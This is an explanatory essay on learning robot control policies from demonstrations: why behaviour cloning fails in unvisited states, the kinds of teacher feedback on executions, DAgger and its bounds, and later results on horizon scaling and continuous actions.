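# Why demonstrations alone leave learned control policies unreliable in unvisited states, and what human feedback on their executions adds

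## Policies learned from demonstrations, and the feedback a teacher can give on their executions

Learning from demonstration builds a controller for a robot or vehicle without anyone writing its rules by hand. A teacher performs the task, a computer records what the teacher did in each situation, and a learning program fits a rule to the recording. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) describes the field as the development of such rules from example mappings of states to actions. The approach is weak when the robot, running on its own, reaches a situation the teacher never demonstrated.

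### A robot that must reach a marked spot

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to drive across a room to a spot marked on the floor. Its *state* is whatever matters for its next decision, which here means its position relative to the spot, its heading and its speed. Its *action* is the forward speed and turn rate sent to the motors. A *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. To teach the robot, a person drives it to the spot with a joystick while software records the state and the person's action many times a second. Each recording is a *demonstration*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) uses nearly the same example, in which an operator at a keyboard steers an agent to a target among obstacles.

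*Behaviour cloning* gets a policy out of these recordings by ordinary supervised learning. Pool the M state-action pairs (s_j, a_j) from all the demonstrations, and write μ(s, θ) for the action that a neural network with adjustable weights θ outputs in state s. Training searches for the weights that make the average squared gap

(1/M) Σ_j ‖a_j − μ(s_j, θ)‖²

as small as possible. Developers usually keep a few demonstrations out of training and compute the same gap on those. The result is the *held-out error*, and nobody has to switch the robot on to get it.

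An *execution* (papers often say "rollout") is one run of the learner's own policy from a starting state. The policy outputs an action in state s_0, the robot's move produces state s_1, and so on for H decision steps, where H is the *horizon*. Each state after s_0 depends on the actions before it, but the formula above doesn't account for this because it sums only over states on the teacher's paths.

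Suppose the cloned policy turns a little too late, and the robot ends up a hand's breadth to the left of every recorded path. It should steer back, but the teacher drove well and never had to steer back from there, so the data contain no example of it. The network still extrapolates an action, which may carry the robot further left and further from the nearest recorded state.

*Covariate shift* is a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets when it runs, while the right action for each state stays the same. *Coverage* is the extent to which the training data include the states that the learner will reach, including failures and near-failures. Fifty almost identical drives make a large dataset with poor coverage. *Compounding error* is the growth of error during an execution because one mistake leads to states where further mistakes are more likely. How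 fast it can grow with the horizon is a question for mathematical proof. It need not be ruinous, and much depends on *recoverability*, which is how little harm one wrong action does if the teacher acts from then on. A late turn delays a robot by a second or two on an open floor but may destroy it at the top of a staircase.

### Three reasons why a cloned policy fails

When the robot misses the spot, an undemonstrated state is only one possible cause, and an engineer cannot identify the cause from the miss alone.

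The teacher may never have shown the robot what to do in the state it has reached. The robot may have started somewhere new, a wheel may have slipped, or the policy's own errors may have taken it there. All three leave the policy without data for that state, but only the last is the feedback loop described above.

A policy can also perform poorly because the teacher demonstrated the task badly. Santana points out that human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, and a policy that imitates them perfectly will do the same. *Learning and Adapting Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Correction* (Argall, Sauser and colleagues, 2010) lists suboptimal demonstrators among the limits of learning from demonstration, along with sparse data and "correspondence issues", the difficulty of mapping a human's movements or controls onto a robot's body.

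The remaining possibility is that the learner generalised wrongly from good data. Suppose a pillar stands between the robot and the spot, and the teacher passes it on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. Every demonstration is good, and the state just in front of the pillar occurs in the data many times. But the action that minimises the average squared difference from the recorded actions is their mean, which for equal left and right turns is straight ahead, into the pillar. The model or its training objective has to change, because neither more demonstrations of the same kind nor a more careful teacher will help.

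Sena and Howard (2019) put part of this into set notation in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*. Let B be all the ways in which the robot should be able to perform the task, b the demonstrations it received, and R everything the trained robot can produce. A demonstration is incorrect if it lies outside B. It is ambiguous if it resembles earlier ones so closely that it adds little or nothing. Undemonstrated states are the parts of B outside both b and R, which the teacher did not show and the robot cannot do.

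Under that last definition, a state stops counting as undemonstrated once the robot can handle it, whether or not the teacher ever went there. A learner that generalises better therefore shrinks the set of undemonstrated states without any new demonstrations. So the line between "never shown" and "wrongly generalised" is clear at the extremes (the pillar on one side, an unvisited corner of the room on the other) but blurred in between. The practical test is to train a different learner on the same recordings, which were adequate if that learner succeeds.

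### Argall's statement of the problem

Brenna Argall described the problem of unvisited states early, in her 2009 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback*. She writes that executions with any policy may at times go badly, for example when a robot enters areas of the state space unseen during demonstration. She proposes using a teacher's feedback on the executions to update the policy. This feedback ranges from a binary mark of good or bad to corrections of the actions taken.

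In Argall's framework, the teacher can give feedback without bringing the robot back to the state in question, because the recorded execution already contains that state. One of her target machines was a mobile robot that balances dynamically as it drives. To demonstrate a recovery from a particular bad moment, the teacher would have to recreate the robot's position, heading and speed, which Argall calls expensive and often impossible. She tested the approach in simulation and on a Segway RMP, a two-wheeled research robot. In a later comparison, *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control on a Mobile Robot*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2012) found that feedback and extra demonstrations put data in different areas of the state and action spaces.

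### What a teacher can add after the first demonstrations

*Feedback on execution* is any judgement or correction that a teacher gives for states the learner itself reached. The term covers several different activities, which the table compares with simply recording more demonstrations.

| What the teacher adds | Whose behaviour determines the states | Must the teacher perform the task? | Does the teacher supply a new action? |
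|---|---|---|---|
| Further demonstration | The teacher's | Yes, from start to finish | Yes |
| Expert label | The learner's | No, but the teacher must name an action for each state | Yes |
| Takeover | The learner's until the teacher steps in, the teacher's afterwards | Yes, for a stretch | Yes |
| Correction | The learner's | No | In part, as a change to the learner's action |
| Critique | The learner's | No | No |
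| Comparison | The learner's, in two or more executions | No | No |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as independent of any particular execution by the learner. Demonstrations also tend to be long. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts the whole episode of a typical demonstration with the few steps of a typical correction. A teacher can use an execution to choose what to demonstrate, for example by watching the robot fail in one corner of the room and then recording a new drive from that corner. But once the teacher takes the joystick, the recorded states are again those a competent driver reaches, so the new recording may also lack the next odd position the robot gets into.

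An *expert label* is the action the teacher says they would have taken in a state the learner reached. The best-known method that uses expert labels is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The robot runs its current policy, the teacher labels every state it visited, and the policy is retrained on the old and new data together. Over several rounds, the data come to include the states the robot actually reaches. The teacher does not drive during the labelling, and it is hard to say what turn rate one would have chosen at a single frozen moment.

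In a *takeover*, the teacher assumes control during the learner's execution. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, describe the usual procedure as pre-training a policy on demonstrations, running it in the real world, and letting a person correct errors as they occur. Because the person steps in at states the current policy has visited, *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes such interventions as a direct answer to covariate shift and compounding error. The teacher's skill still matters, and *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, assumes that takeover data is mixed in quality. It cites work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the robot's hand jump.

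A *correction* specifies how the learner's action should have differed. In the notation of *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, the teacher sees a stretch of execution ξ and supplies a change Δξ such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ. The change need not be exact. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) studies relative corrections, which give a direction ("more to the left") but no size. Its learner keeps a set of actions consistent with the advice, where other methods would fit a single target. In *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2008) translated a teacher's high-level advice into continuous-valued changes to the recorded actions of a Segway robot on a positioning task much like the one above.

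In a *critique*, the teacher rates a stretch of execution without saying what the robot should have done instead. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a system for collecting human feedback, calls this evaluative feedback and includes both yes-or-no marks and numeric scores. In a comparison, the teacher says which of two executions was better. Someone who cannot drive the robot can give either kind of feedback, but both give limited information. For example, a bad mark on a left swerve rules out that swerve but doesn't indicate which other turn rate would be better.

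Expert labels and takeovers contain teacher actions, so they are still demonstrations, collected in states the learner reached. Only critiques, comparisons and corrections strictly involve no further demonstration. If a policy improves after takeovers, that is evidence that teacher actions in those states help, but not that the teacher's judgements alone would have improved the policy.

Corrections can be hard to separate from demonstrations. In *Demonstration, Tactile Correction and Multiple Training Data Sources for Robot Motion Control*, Argall, Sauser and Billard let a teacher nudge a humanoid's arm through touch pads while it executes its policy. Each touch shifts the arm's pose slightly, and the software records the shifted pose. After the run, the algorithm treats the corrected execution as a new demonstration, even though the teacher never performed the whole reach. The nudges also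 change where the arm goes next, so the teacher partly determines which states it visits later.

Papers do not use these terms consistently, so it is safer to check what the person physically did than to rely on the label. *From Action Labels to Sets* calls interventions "absolute corrections", while in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) a correction means that the teacher takes hold of the robot and changes its motion by hand. The algorithm can also turn what the teacher did into a different kind of feedback. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) starts from takeovers and converts each one into preferences between actions across a series of forecast states.

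### What proofs, simulations, robot trials and studies of teachers can establish

A proof covers every task that meets its assumptions. An upper bound guarantees that a method's loss stays below some level, while a lower bound shows that there is a task on which every method of a certain kind does badly. An engineer cannot determine from either bound whether a particular robot's task resembles that bad case. The assumptions about the teacher also need checking, because in the standard account of expert labels, as Santana describes it, the expert is an oracle that returns the correct action for any state on request.

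Simulation gives researchers control they cannot get in a physical laboratory. They can restart the robot from exactly the same state, run the policy thousands of times, and replace the human with a program that does not get tired. They can therefore change the source of the data and hold everything else fixed, which makes simulation the best place to find out *why* a method helps. It cannot show that the method will still help with real friction or a real person. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* acknowledges both limits. It assumes an expert who always knows the best corrective action and demonstrates it accurately, and all its experiments were run in simulation.

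Robot trials include friction, sensor noise and delays. But executions are slow, so there are few of them, and the experiments often change several things at once. In the touch-pad work, the humanoid grasped objects better after the corrections, but one person had given the demonstrations by remote control and a different person gave the corrections through the pads. The trial shows that the whole procedure worked on that robot, but not how much of the gain came from correction itself and how much from a second teacher with a better interface.

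Sena and Howard asked 30 people with no background in robotics to guide a small arm through a maze, then checked whether the trained robot could reach the goal from each of 140 starting points. In this experiment and a second one with 36 people, feedback and guidance made teaching roughly 169 to 180 per cent more efficient than unguided teaching. Efficiency is the share of the task the robot has learned divided by the number of demonstrations, so a teacher can raise it by stopping sooner as well as by teaching better.

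*Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people familiar with remote control supervise a simulated robot and take over when they thought it necessary, which tended to be when its progress had stalled. The researchers then compared each human action with the robot action it replaced, using an estimate of how well the task would go afterwards. The human action scored higher in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. Eight people are too few to establish the rate for teachers in general, but the results show that a practised human supervisor can fall well short of an oracle.

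## Proofs for discrete actions: how errors grow, and what expert labels change

Suppose two teachers drive the small wheeled robot to its marked spot and choose the same action in every state that either of them visits. They would act differently only on a patch of floor just left of their usual paths, where one would steer gently back and the other would stop and turn in place. Neither ever drives there, so their recordings are identical, and a learning program will produce the same policy from both. On that patch, the policy can match at most one of the two teachers.

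This is a problem of *identifiability*, meaning that two explanations predict exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can show which is true. More drives of the same kind, a bigger network or longer training won't help. If the network does act correctly on the patch, it is only because the way it extrapolates happens to suit the task. A single expert label on the patch is enough to distinguish the two teachers. A critique can also distinguish them if the policy tries one of the two actions there and the teacher marks it good or bad.

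This matters only if the robot reaches the patch, and a learner may often reach states that its teacher rarely or never visits. Suppose a state appears in 1 of every 1,000 demonstrations, but the learner, being clumsier, reaches it in 1 of every 5 executions. The probability that n independent demonstrations all miss the state is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% only at n = 2,995. For n independent executions by the learner, the probability is 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 14. If a teacher labels the states the learner visits, 14 executions therefore give at least a 95% chance of getting a label for this state, which would otherwise take about 3,000 demonstrations. If the teacher never reaches the state, ordinary demonstrations will not include it, however many are collected.

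The example favors expert labels in two ways. It treats a state as covered after one appearance, though a learner may need many examples. It also assumes that the learner visits that state 200 times as often as the teacher. The rest of the theory is about whether a trained policy would go there that often.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage a cloned policy's mistakes can do. Their result is easiest to state for discrete actions, such as left, right and straight on, because the learner then either agrees with the teacher or doesn't. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π for H steps. Write π* for the teacher's policy. Let ε be the probability that the learner disagrees with the teacher, averaged over the states on the *teacher's* paths.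 With enough held-out demonstrations, ε is just the held-out error. The theorem, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε.

The proof bounds the chance that the learner makes its first mistake, meaning its first disagreement with the teacher, at each step. Until then it has taken the same actions as the teacher, so it meets the same states with the same probabilities. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the chance that the learner would disagree with the teacher at step t of the teacher's own run. After that mistake, the learner may incur the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most H in total. Adding up over all steps gives an extra cost of at most H(ε_1 + … + ε_H). Since the ε_t average to ε, their sum is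 Hε, and the bound is H²ε. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can affect.

Take a run of 100 steps in which the policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step while it is on course. If it never finds its way back, it is off course at step t with probability 1 − 0.99^t, and summing over the run gives about 37 expected steps off course. If it undoes each slip at once, the expected number is 1. The gap widens with the horizon:

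| Horizon H | Expected steps off course, no recovery | Expected steps off course, immediate recovery | H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.9 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 2 | 400 |
| 400 | 302.8 | 4 | 1,600 |

Doubling the horizon from 50 to 100 steps more than triples the expected number of steps off course. The growth then slows, because a robot can't be off course for more steps than the run contains. For the same reason, the bound H²ε is useful only while ε is below 1/H. At 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100, which any policy meets. At a 0.1% error rate, the bound is 10 and the expected number of steps off course is about 4.9.

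The bound is "tight", which means that the cost of some tasks does grow with H²ε. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction to make the next. The program is trained on correct previous outputs but has to use its own at test time. For an error rate of 1% and a sequence length of 100, his formula gives about 29 expected mistakes. The example shows that nobody can prove a better bound from held-out error alone, but it doesn't show that most robot tasks behave like this.

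*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning (2020)* describes this kind of argument as "reducing" imitation to supervised learning. One proves that a policy that predicts the expert's actions well also performs well, and then any standard supervised learning algorithm can be used to train it. For cloning, the bound on performance loss grows as the prediction error times H², where H is the number of steps in the task, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks.

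### Recoverability

Ross and colleagues also give a theorem with a better exchange rate. It has two new ingredients. One is the learner's error on the states that it reaches *itself*; call that ε_own. The other is a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. A small u means high recoverability. The theorem is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u·H·ε_own.

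To see why, imagine a series of runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the teacher controls the rest, with t increasing from 0 (all teacher) to H (all learner). Each increase gives the learner one more step. This changes the cost only if the learner disagrees with the teacher at that step, and then by at most u, because the teacher controls every later step. Adding up the H changes gives the bound.

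The theorem holds for any policy, including a cloned one, but cloning controls only ε, and ε_own may be far larger. In the 100-step example, the policy that never recovers disagrees with the teacher in about 1% of the states on the teacher's paths but in 37% of the states on its own paths (counting every step off course as a disagreement). If the teacher could have corrected the error in one step, then u = 1 and the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.37 = 37, which equals the damage calculated above. Training on the teacher's labels in the off-course states could reduce that 37%.

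The 37 steps could also have arisen because no one, including the teacher, can recover from the mistake, as when a robot has fallen down a staircase. Then u is about H, so u·H·ε_own is about H²ε_own, which is no better than what cloning offers. Labels given after the fall are worthless because no action there makes any difference. Only a lower error rate at the top of the stairs will help, and ordinary demonstrations that pass close to the stairs may teach that as well as labels do. A learner may therefore fail to recover either because it hasn't learned a recovery the teacher knows or because no recovery is possible, and expert labels fix only the first problem.

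### DAgger, step by step

Reducing ε_own requires data from the states the learner itself visits, but those states can change whenever the policy is retrained. Ross and Bagnell proposed two ways around this in 2010. *Forward training* learns a separate policy for each time step, in order, using the states that the earlier policies produce. It is impractical for long tasks because it needs H policies and training can't stop early. The other method, SMILe, starts with the expert in full control and gradually shifts probability to a random mixture of learned policies. Some policies in the mixture are worse than others, and the robot may draw a bad one at any step.

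DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced the year after, produces a single ordinary policy. The program trains a first policy on the expert's demonstrations. In each later round, the current policy runs, the expert labels the states it visited, and the program retrains on all the pairs collected so far. After N rounds, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. Optionally, the expert controls a random share β of the steps during collection. This helps keep the data relevant, because early policies are bad and may spend whole runs in states that a better policy would never visit. The proof only requires that the average of β over the rounds goes to zero. In the simplest version, the expert controls every step in the first round and none after that, and Ross and colleagues found that this version often did best.

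The guarantee comes from the theory of *online learning*, which deals with repeated decisions under losses that keep changing. In round i the program commits to a policy π_i. It then finds out the loss L_i, which is how much a policy disagrees with the expert on the states that π_i visited. *Regret* is the difference between the program's average loss over the rounds and the average loss of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. A method is "no-regret" if this difference, γ_N after N rounds, shrinks to zero:

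(1/N) Σ L_i(π_i) ≤ min_π (1/N) Σ L_i(π) + γ_N.

Each term L_i(π_i) on the left is a policy's error on its own states, ε_own. The minimum on the right, written ε_N below, is the error of the best single policy on all the collected states together. The ε_own values of the N policies therefore average at most ε_N + γ_N. At least one policy must do no worse than the average, so its error on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N.

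It remains to check that DAgger is no-regret. Retraining on everything so far amounts to picking the policy that would have done best in all past rounds, a strategy known as Follow-the-Leader. If the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), the regret of Follow-the-Leader falls roughly as 1/N. After about u·H rounds, ignoring logarithms, the leftover term adds only a constant to the total cost, and the result is

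J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u·H·ε_N + O(1).

For a fixed u, the bound now grows in proportion to H. When u is about H, the bound is again quadratic in H, for the reason given with the staircase.

The theorem does not guarantee that ε_N is small. If no policy in the class can imitate the expert over all the states collected, ε_N stays large however many rounds there are. The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover the policies that most people now train, because the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. Finally, the round counts above assume unlimited data in each round. With only a few executions per round, the basic version of the proof requires on the order of u²H² rounds, or about a million for a task of 1,000 steps with u = 1, although 20 were enough in the original tests.

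### The original tests: a kart, a plumber and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. The kart drove at a fixed speed on a track that floats in space, so a steering error could send it over the edge. When it fell, the game put it back in the middle of the track. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each game image. The policy set the steering five times a second, using a linear function of the pixel colours in the image after it was shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Every method got 20 rounds of one lap each, with about 1,000 data points per lap.

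Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps. The person's laps were nearly all alike, and none showed a recovery from the kind of mistake the learner made. The SMILe policy still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. After 5 rounds, DAgger's policy almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. This strongly supports the coverage argument, though the test used a single track, and the game keeps u low by lifting a fallen kart back onto the road.

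In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. The learner received only 27,152 features of the game image and chose which of four buttons to press five times a second. The researchers collected 5,000 data points per round for 20 rounds and measured how far Mario got along randomly generated stages, which averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger reached 2,980 in its simplest version and 3,030 when the expert's share of control started at 100% and halved each round. The cloned policy levelled off well below that because Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a good distance, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when pressed against one.

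The halving schedule probably did better for the same reason. Ross and colleagues suggest that in the simplest version, early rounds collected near-identical data because Mario was stuck, whereas occasional expert control got him moving again and made the data more varied. Too much expert control was also bad, since performance was still rising at the end of the 20 rounds when the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round.

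The remaining test was handwriting recognition on about 6,600 words. The program read each word from left to right and used its guess for one letter to help predict the next. It got 82% of characters right without using the previous guess, 83.6% when it used that guess but had trained on correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. DAgger helps more when a mistake changes more of the learner's later input. The gain here is small, as expected, because only one input feature depends on the program's earlier guesses, and the image of the next letter is the same whether or not the last guess was wrong.

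### The reply: cloning may already be linear

For more than a decade, the standard account was that the error of behavior cloning grows quadratically with the horizon and that DAgger reduces this to linear growth on recoverable tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this account compares a pessimistic analysis of cloning with an optimistic analysis of DAgger.

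They study cloning with the *logarithmic loss*. The policy assigns a probability to each action, and training minimises the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over the recorded pairs, so that a policy pays heavily for giving a low probability to something the teacher did. This is routine practice and needs no new algorithm. They then assume that the teacher is deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state at the same step, and that the policy class Π contains the teacher's policy exactly, a condition known as *realizability*. With n demonstrations and rewards of up to 1 per step, the cloned policy's shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

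8·H·log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The older analysis gives H² where this has H.

Whether the result is linear in the horizon H depends on log|Π|, which measures roughly how much information it takes to pick out one policy. If a single network controls every step, which Foster and colleagues call *parameter sharing*, log|Π| needn't grow with H. Almost everyone who trains controllers does this. If each step has its own rule, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, and the result is quadratic again.

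Suppose there are a million candidate policies and δ is 5%. To keep the shortfall within a tenth of the maximum reward, the new bound requires about 1,400 demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The old bound requires about 17,000 at 100 steps and 170,000 at 1,000 steps, if its unstated constant is 1. These figures don't indicate how much data to collect in practice, because a real network has vastly more than a million settings, but they do show that the required number of demonstrations no longer grows with the horizon.

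This result is compatible with the tight quadratic bound because the two bounds rest on different counts. Ross and Bagnell counted wrong steps, whereas Foster and colleagues count runs in which the learner would disagree with the teacher at least once. Let ρ be the probability of such a run. It is the same whether the teacher or the learner is in control, because the two take identical actions, and so meet identical states, until they first disagree. The mismatch between the teacher's states and the learner's, which caused the earlier difficulty, therefore doesn't affect ρ. A run without disagreement loses nothing and any other run loses at most H, so the shortfall is at most H·ρ. Under realizability, each demonstration that the policy matches throughout is evidence that ρ is small, so ρ falls roughly as 1/n.

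The quadratic argument has two steps. Each can be tight on its own, but under these assumptions no single policy makes both tight. A policy that is wrong at every step in one run out of n has a per-step error ε of 1/n, so H²ε is H²/n, yet it can lose at most H/n because all its errors fall in the same few runs. If a policy instead makes at most one error in any run, ρ is H times the per-step error, so n demonstrations that force ρ down to about 1/n also force the per-step error down to about 1/(nH).

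In the opening example, the learner reaches some state in 20% of its runs, while the teacher does so in 0.1%. By the same reasoning, the learner must disagree with the teacher somewhere in at least 19.9% of the *teacher's* runs, so ordinary demonstrations reveal the disagreement. If the class contains a policy that matches the teacher, a moderate number of demonstrations will rule out the learner's current policy, and the robot will stop reaching the state before anyone has labelled it. Expert labels keep their 200-fold advantage only where the disagreement remains after training, which may well happen if no policy in the class matches the teacher.

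### When expert labels add nothing, and when they still help

Foster and colleagues also prove that for any n and H there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every algorithm, with or without expert labels on its own executions, has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times H/n. This lower bound holds even though u is 1 in this task, and even if the algorithm knows exactly how actions change the state.

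In a simple case of this sort, a run begins in a rare state with probability 1/n and stays there whatever anyone does, and each wrong action in that state adds 1 to the loss. About 37% of the time, n runs all miss the rare state. The learner must then guess what the teacher would do in it, and a wrong guess adds H to the loss of every run that begins there. Putting the learner in control doesn't change this, because its mistakes don't make the rare state any more common.

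This is weaker than saying that expert labels never help. It says that no method of using labels beats cloning on *every* class of policies at once. Foster and colleagues themselves give examples in which labels help a great deal:

- With a separate rule for each time step, DAgger's guarantee is better than cloning's, by a factor of about H/u. This agrees with the older theory, much of which studied that setting.
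- Sometimes the teacher's behaviour is hard to imitate but its mistakes are easy to repair. In a two-step task, the first action may follow a complicated random pattern that would take a huge number of demonstrations to learn. DAgger can give up on the first step and learn the simple correction at the second.
- Some states would reveal which teacher one is dealing with, but the teacher never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits such a state can settle the matter in a few runs. DAgger doesn't, because it has no reason to go looking.

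Foster and colleagues also consider a teacher who reports how much worse each possible action would be than the teacher's own choice. This is the closest the theory comes to a critique, though it gives much more information than a mark of good or bad. In their example, these reports help enormously when they concern states the learner reached, but not at all when they are added to the demonstrations. The examples are contrived, as Foster and colleagues concede of two of them, but contrived counterexamples are enough to refute both the claim that labels never help and the claim that they always do.

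When the teacher sometimes chooses different actions in the same state, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows with H², even with a single shared network, and expert labels don't remove this worst case. The number grows linearly with H again if no single action can change the outcome by much, for better or worse.

### Walker2d and BeamRider

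In the same paper, Foster and colleagues tested experimentally whether the horizon has no effect. They used two environments. Walker2d is a simulated two-legged figure that must walk right, with a state of 17 numbers and an action of 6. Its teacher was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game with 9 actions and the screen image as the state. Its teacher was a publicly available trained network. They recorded demonstrations at horizons from 50 to 500 steps, cloned the teacher with the logarithmic loss, and compared the rewards.

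The researchers scaled the rewards so that the teacher's average total was the same at every horizon. On that scale, a shortfall in the clone's reward that grows linearly with the horizon should appear as a flat line, and for Walker2d it did. For BeamRider, the shortfall shrank slightly as the horizon grew. The researchers suggest this is because longer demonstrations contain more state-action pairs. On Walker2d, training with the squared error used earlier for the wheeled robot did about as well as training with the logarithmic loss.

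In two further tasks, the clone got worse as the horizon grew, slightly in a simple lane-changing game and clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order. The researchers suggest that longer bracket sequences need a more complicated policy, so log|Π| increases with H. As a rough check, they used the size of the teacher network's weights as a stand-in for complexity, and it rose steeply for brackets but only mildly for lane changing.

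The tests support the claim about cloning but provide no evidence about the comparison with expert labels, because they included no online method. The setup also guaranteed that the theory's main assumption held. The student network had the same architecture as the teacher network, so some setting of its weights would reproduce the teacher exactly, and the teacher always took its most likely action.

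### Assumptions that real controllers may break

The most worrying assumption is realizability, which means that some setting of the policy's weights can reproduce the teacher. A human teacher sees the whole room, remembers what happened a moment ago and knows what the robot is for, while the policy may get only one camera image. In that case, no setting of the weights can reproduce the teacher. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification (2025)* calls the resulting error irreducible because, for a given teacher and policy class, neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. The paper adds that much of the earlier theory avoided the issue.

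DAgger's original tests almost certainly broke the assumption that the policy class contains the expert, so the 2011 experiments don't contradict the 2024 theorem. The Mario policy was a set of linear rules on image features, and it had to imitate a planner that could look into the game's future. In the kart game, the policy was a linear function of a thumbnail image, which is very unlikely to match a person's steering exactly. Cloning failed to improve there with more data, which should not last long when the class contains the expert, and labels in the learner's own states made up for this failure.

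When the policy class doesn't contain the teacher, how error grows with the horizon H depends on how one measures the misfit. Foster and colleagues show that if the best available policy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states on the teacher's paths, cloning that minimises the number of disagreements can again lose H²ε. Under a much stricter measure, which compares the probabilities of whole runs, cloning with the logarithmic loss keeps its linear scaling. They leave open how much expert labels help in this setting. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier (2025)* studies misfit for cloning without new data, and warns that results in this area are hard to compare because they define the supervised error in incompatible ways.

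Other assumptions are also doubtful in practice. People rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so a human teacher is closer to the random case, which has slower rates. The theorem also compares teacher and learner in one fixed environment, so the robot must start its runs in the same kinds of places as the teacher did, and the floor must be just as slippery. *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey, advises engineers to look for the causes of failed imitation in data coverage, training choices and changes at deployment, rather than in supervised learning itself. Finally, motors take continuous commands. A learner that predicts a turn rate is nearly always slightly off, so the notion of a run with no disagreement is no longer useful, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous (2025)* shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon even when the robot's dynamics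 are stable.

Foster and colleagues think that cloning is probably unstable in practice and that interaction probably helps, but that the usual assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

### Counting labels instead of runs

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, keep the assumptions of a deterministic teacher and a policy class that contains it, but measure the supervision required by counting labelled states. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, so a demonstration of 1,000 steps and an execution with 1,000 labels each count as one.

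Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert for a label there and immediately updates the policy. After N labels, the shortfall is at most about u·H·log|Π|/N. If one label costs C times as much as one recorded state-action pair, and each step can earn a reward of up to 1, cloning on the same budget has a shortfall of at most about H²·log|Π|/(C·N). STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below H/u. In a 100-step task where the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of 1 unit of reward, labels would be worth buying unless they cost about 100 times as much as recorded steps. If one mistake loses 50 units, the break-even price falls to about twice that of a recorded step.

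In the example with the rare odd state, the gain comes from sampling more starting states and does not depend on the learner's own mistakes. A demonstration that starts in an ordinary state provides H labels, none of them for the odd state. Spreading the same H labels over H separate executions gives H chances of starting in the odd state. This is consistent with the lower bound, which limits what can be learned from n runs, because this method uses H times as many.

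Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated movement tasks of 1,000 steps, with trained networks as the experts. When a label counted the same as a recorded step, STAGGER performed better than cloning and its results varied less. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. They also propose a hybrid that first discards every policy that conflicts with the existing demonstrations and then collects labels, and they construct a task on which it needs less data than learning from demonstrations or labels alone.

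The accounting leaves out the executions. One label per run means as many runs as labels, which takes almost no effort in a simulator but a great deal on a robot that somebody has to carry back to the start. C is also unlikely to be 1 for a human teacher, because labelling isolated moments is hard, whereas someone who is already driving records thousands of steps with little extra effort. Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of corrective driving may take less effort than labelling each state in it separately, but they leave accounting for the effort of such takeovers to later work.

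## Proofs for continuous control: how demonstrations alone can fail

The bounds for discrete actions depend on how often the policy disagrees with the teacher. A policy that outputs a turn rate would disagree at nearly every step, however small its errors, so the bounds would guarantee only that its loss is no greater than the maximum possible.

More data can shrink a learner's error without ever making its actions exactly match the teacher's. Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie give a small example in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. The teacher's action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1, and the learner gets n exact samples of the function. The learner's typical error shrinks like 1/n. But in the worst case, the probability that it outputs exactly the teacher's action is zero, however large n is.

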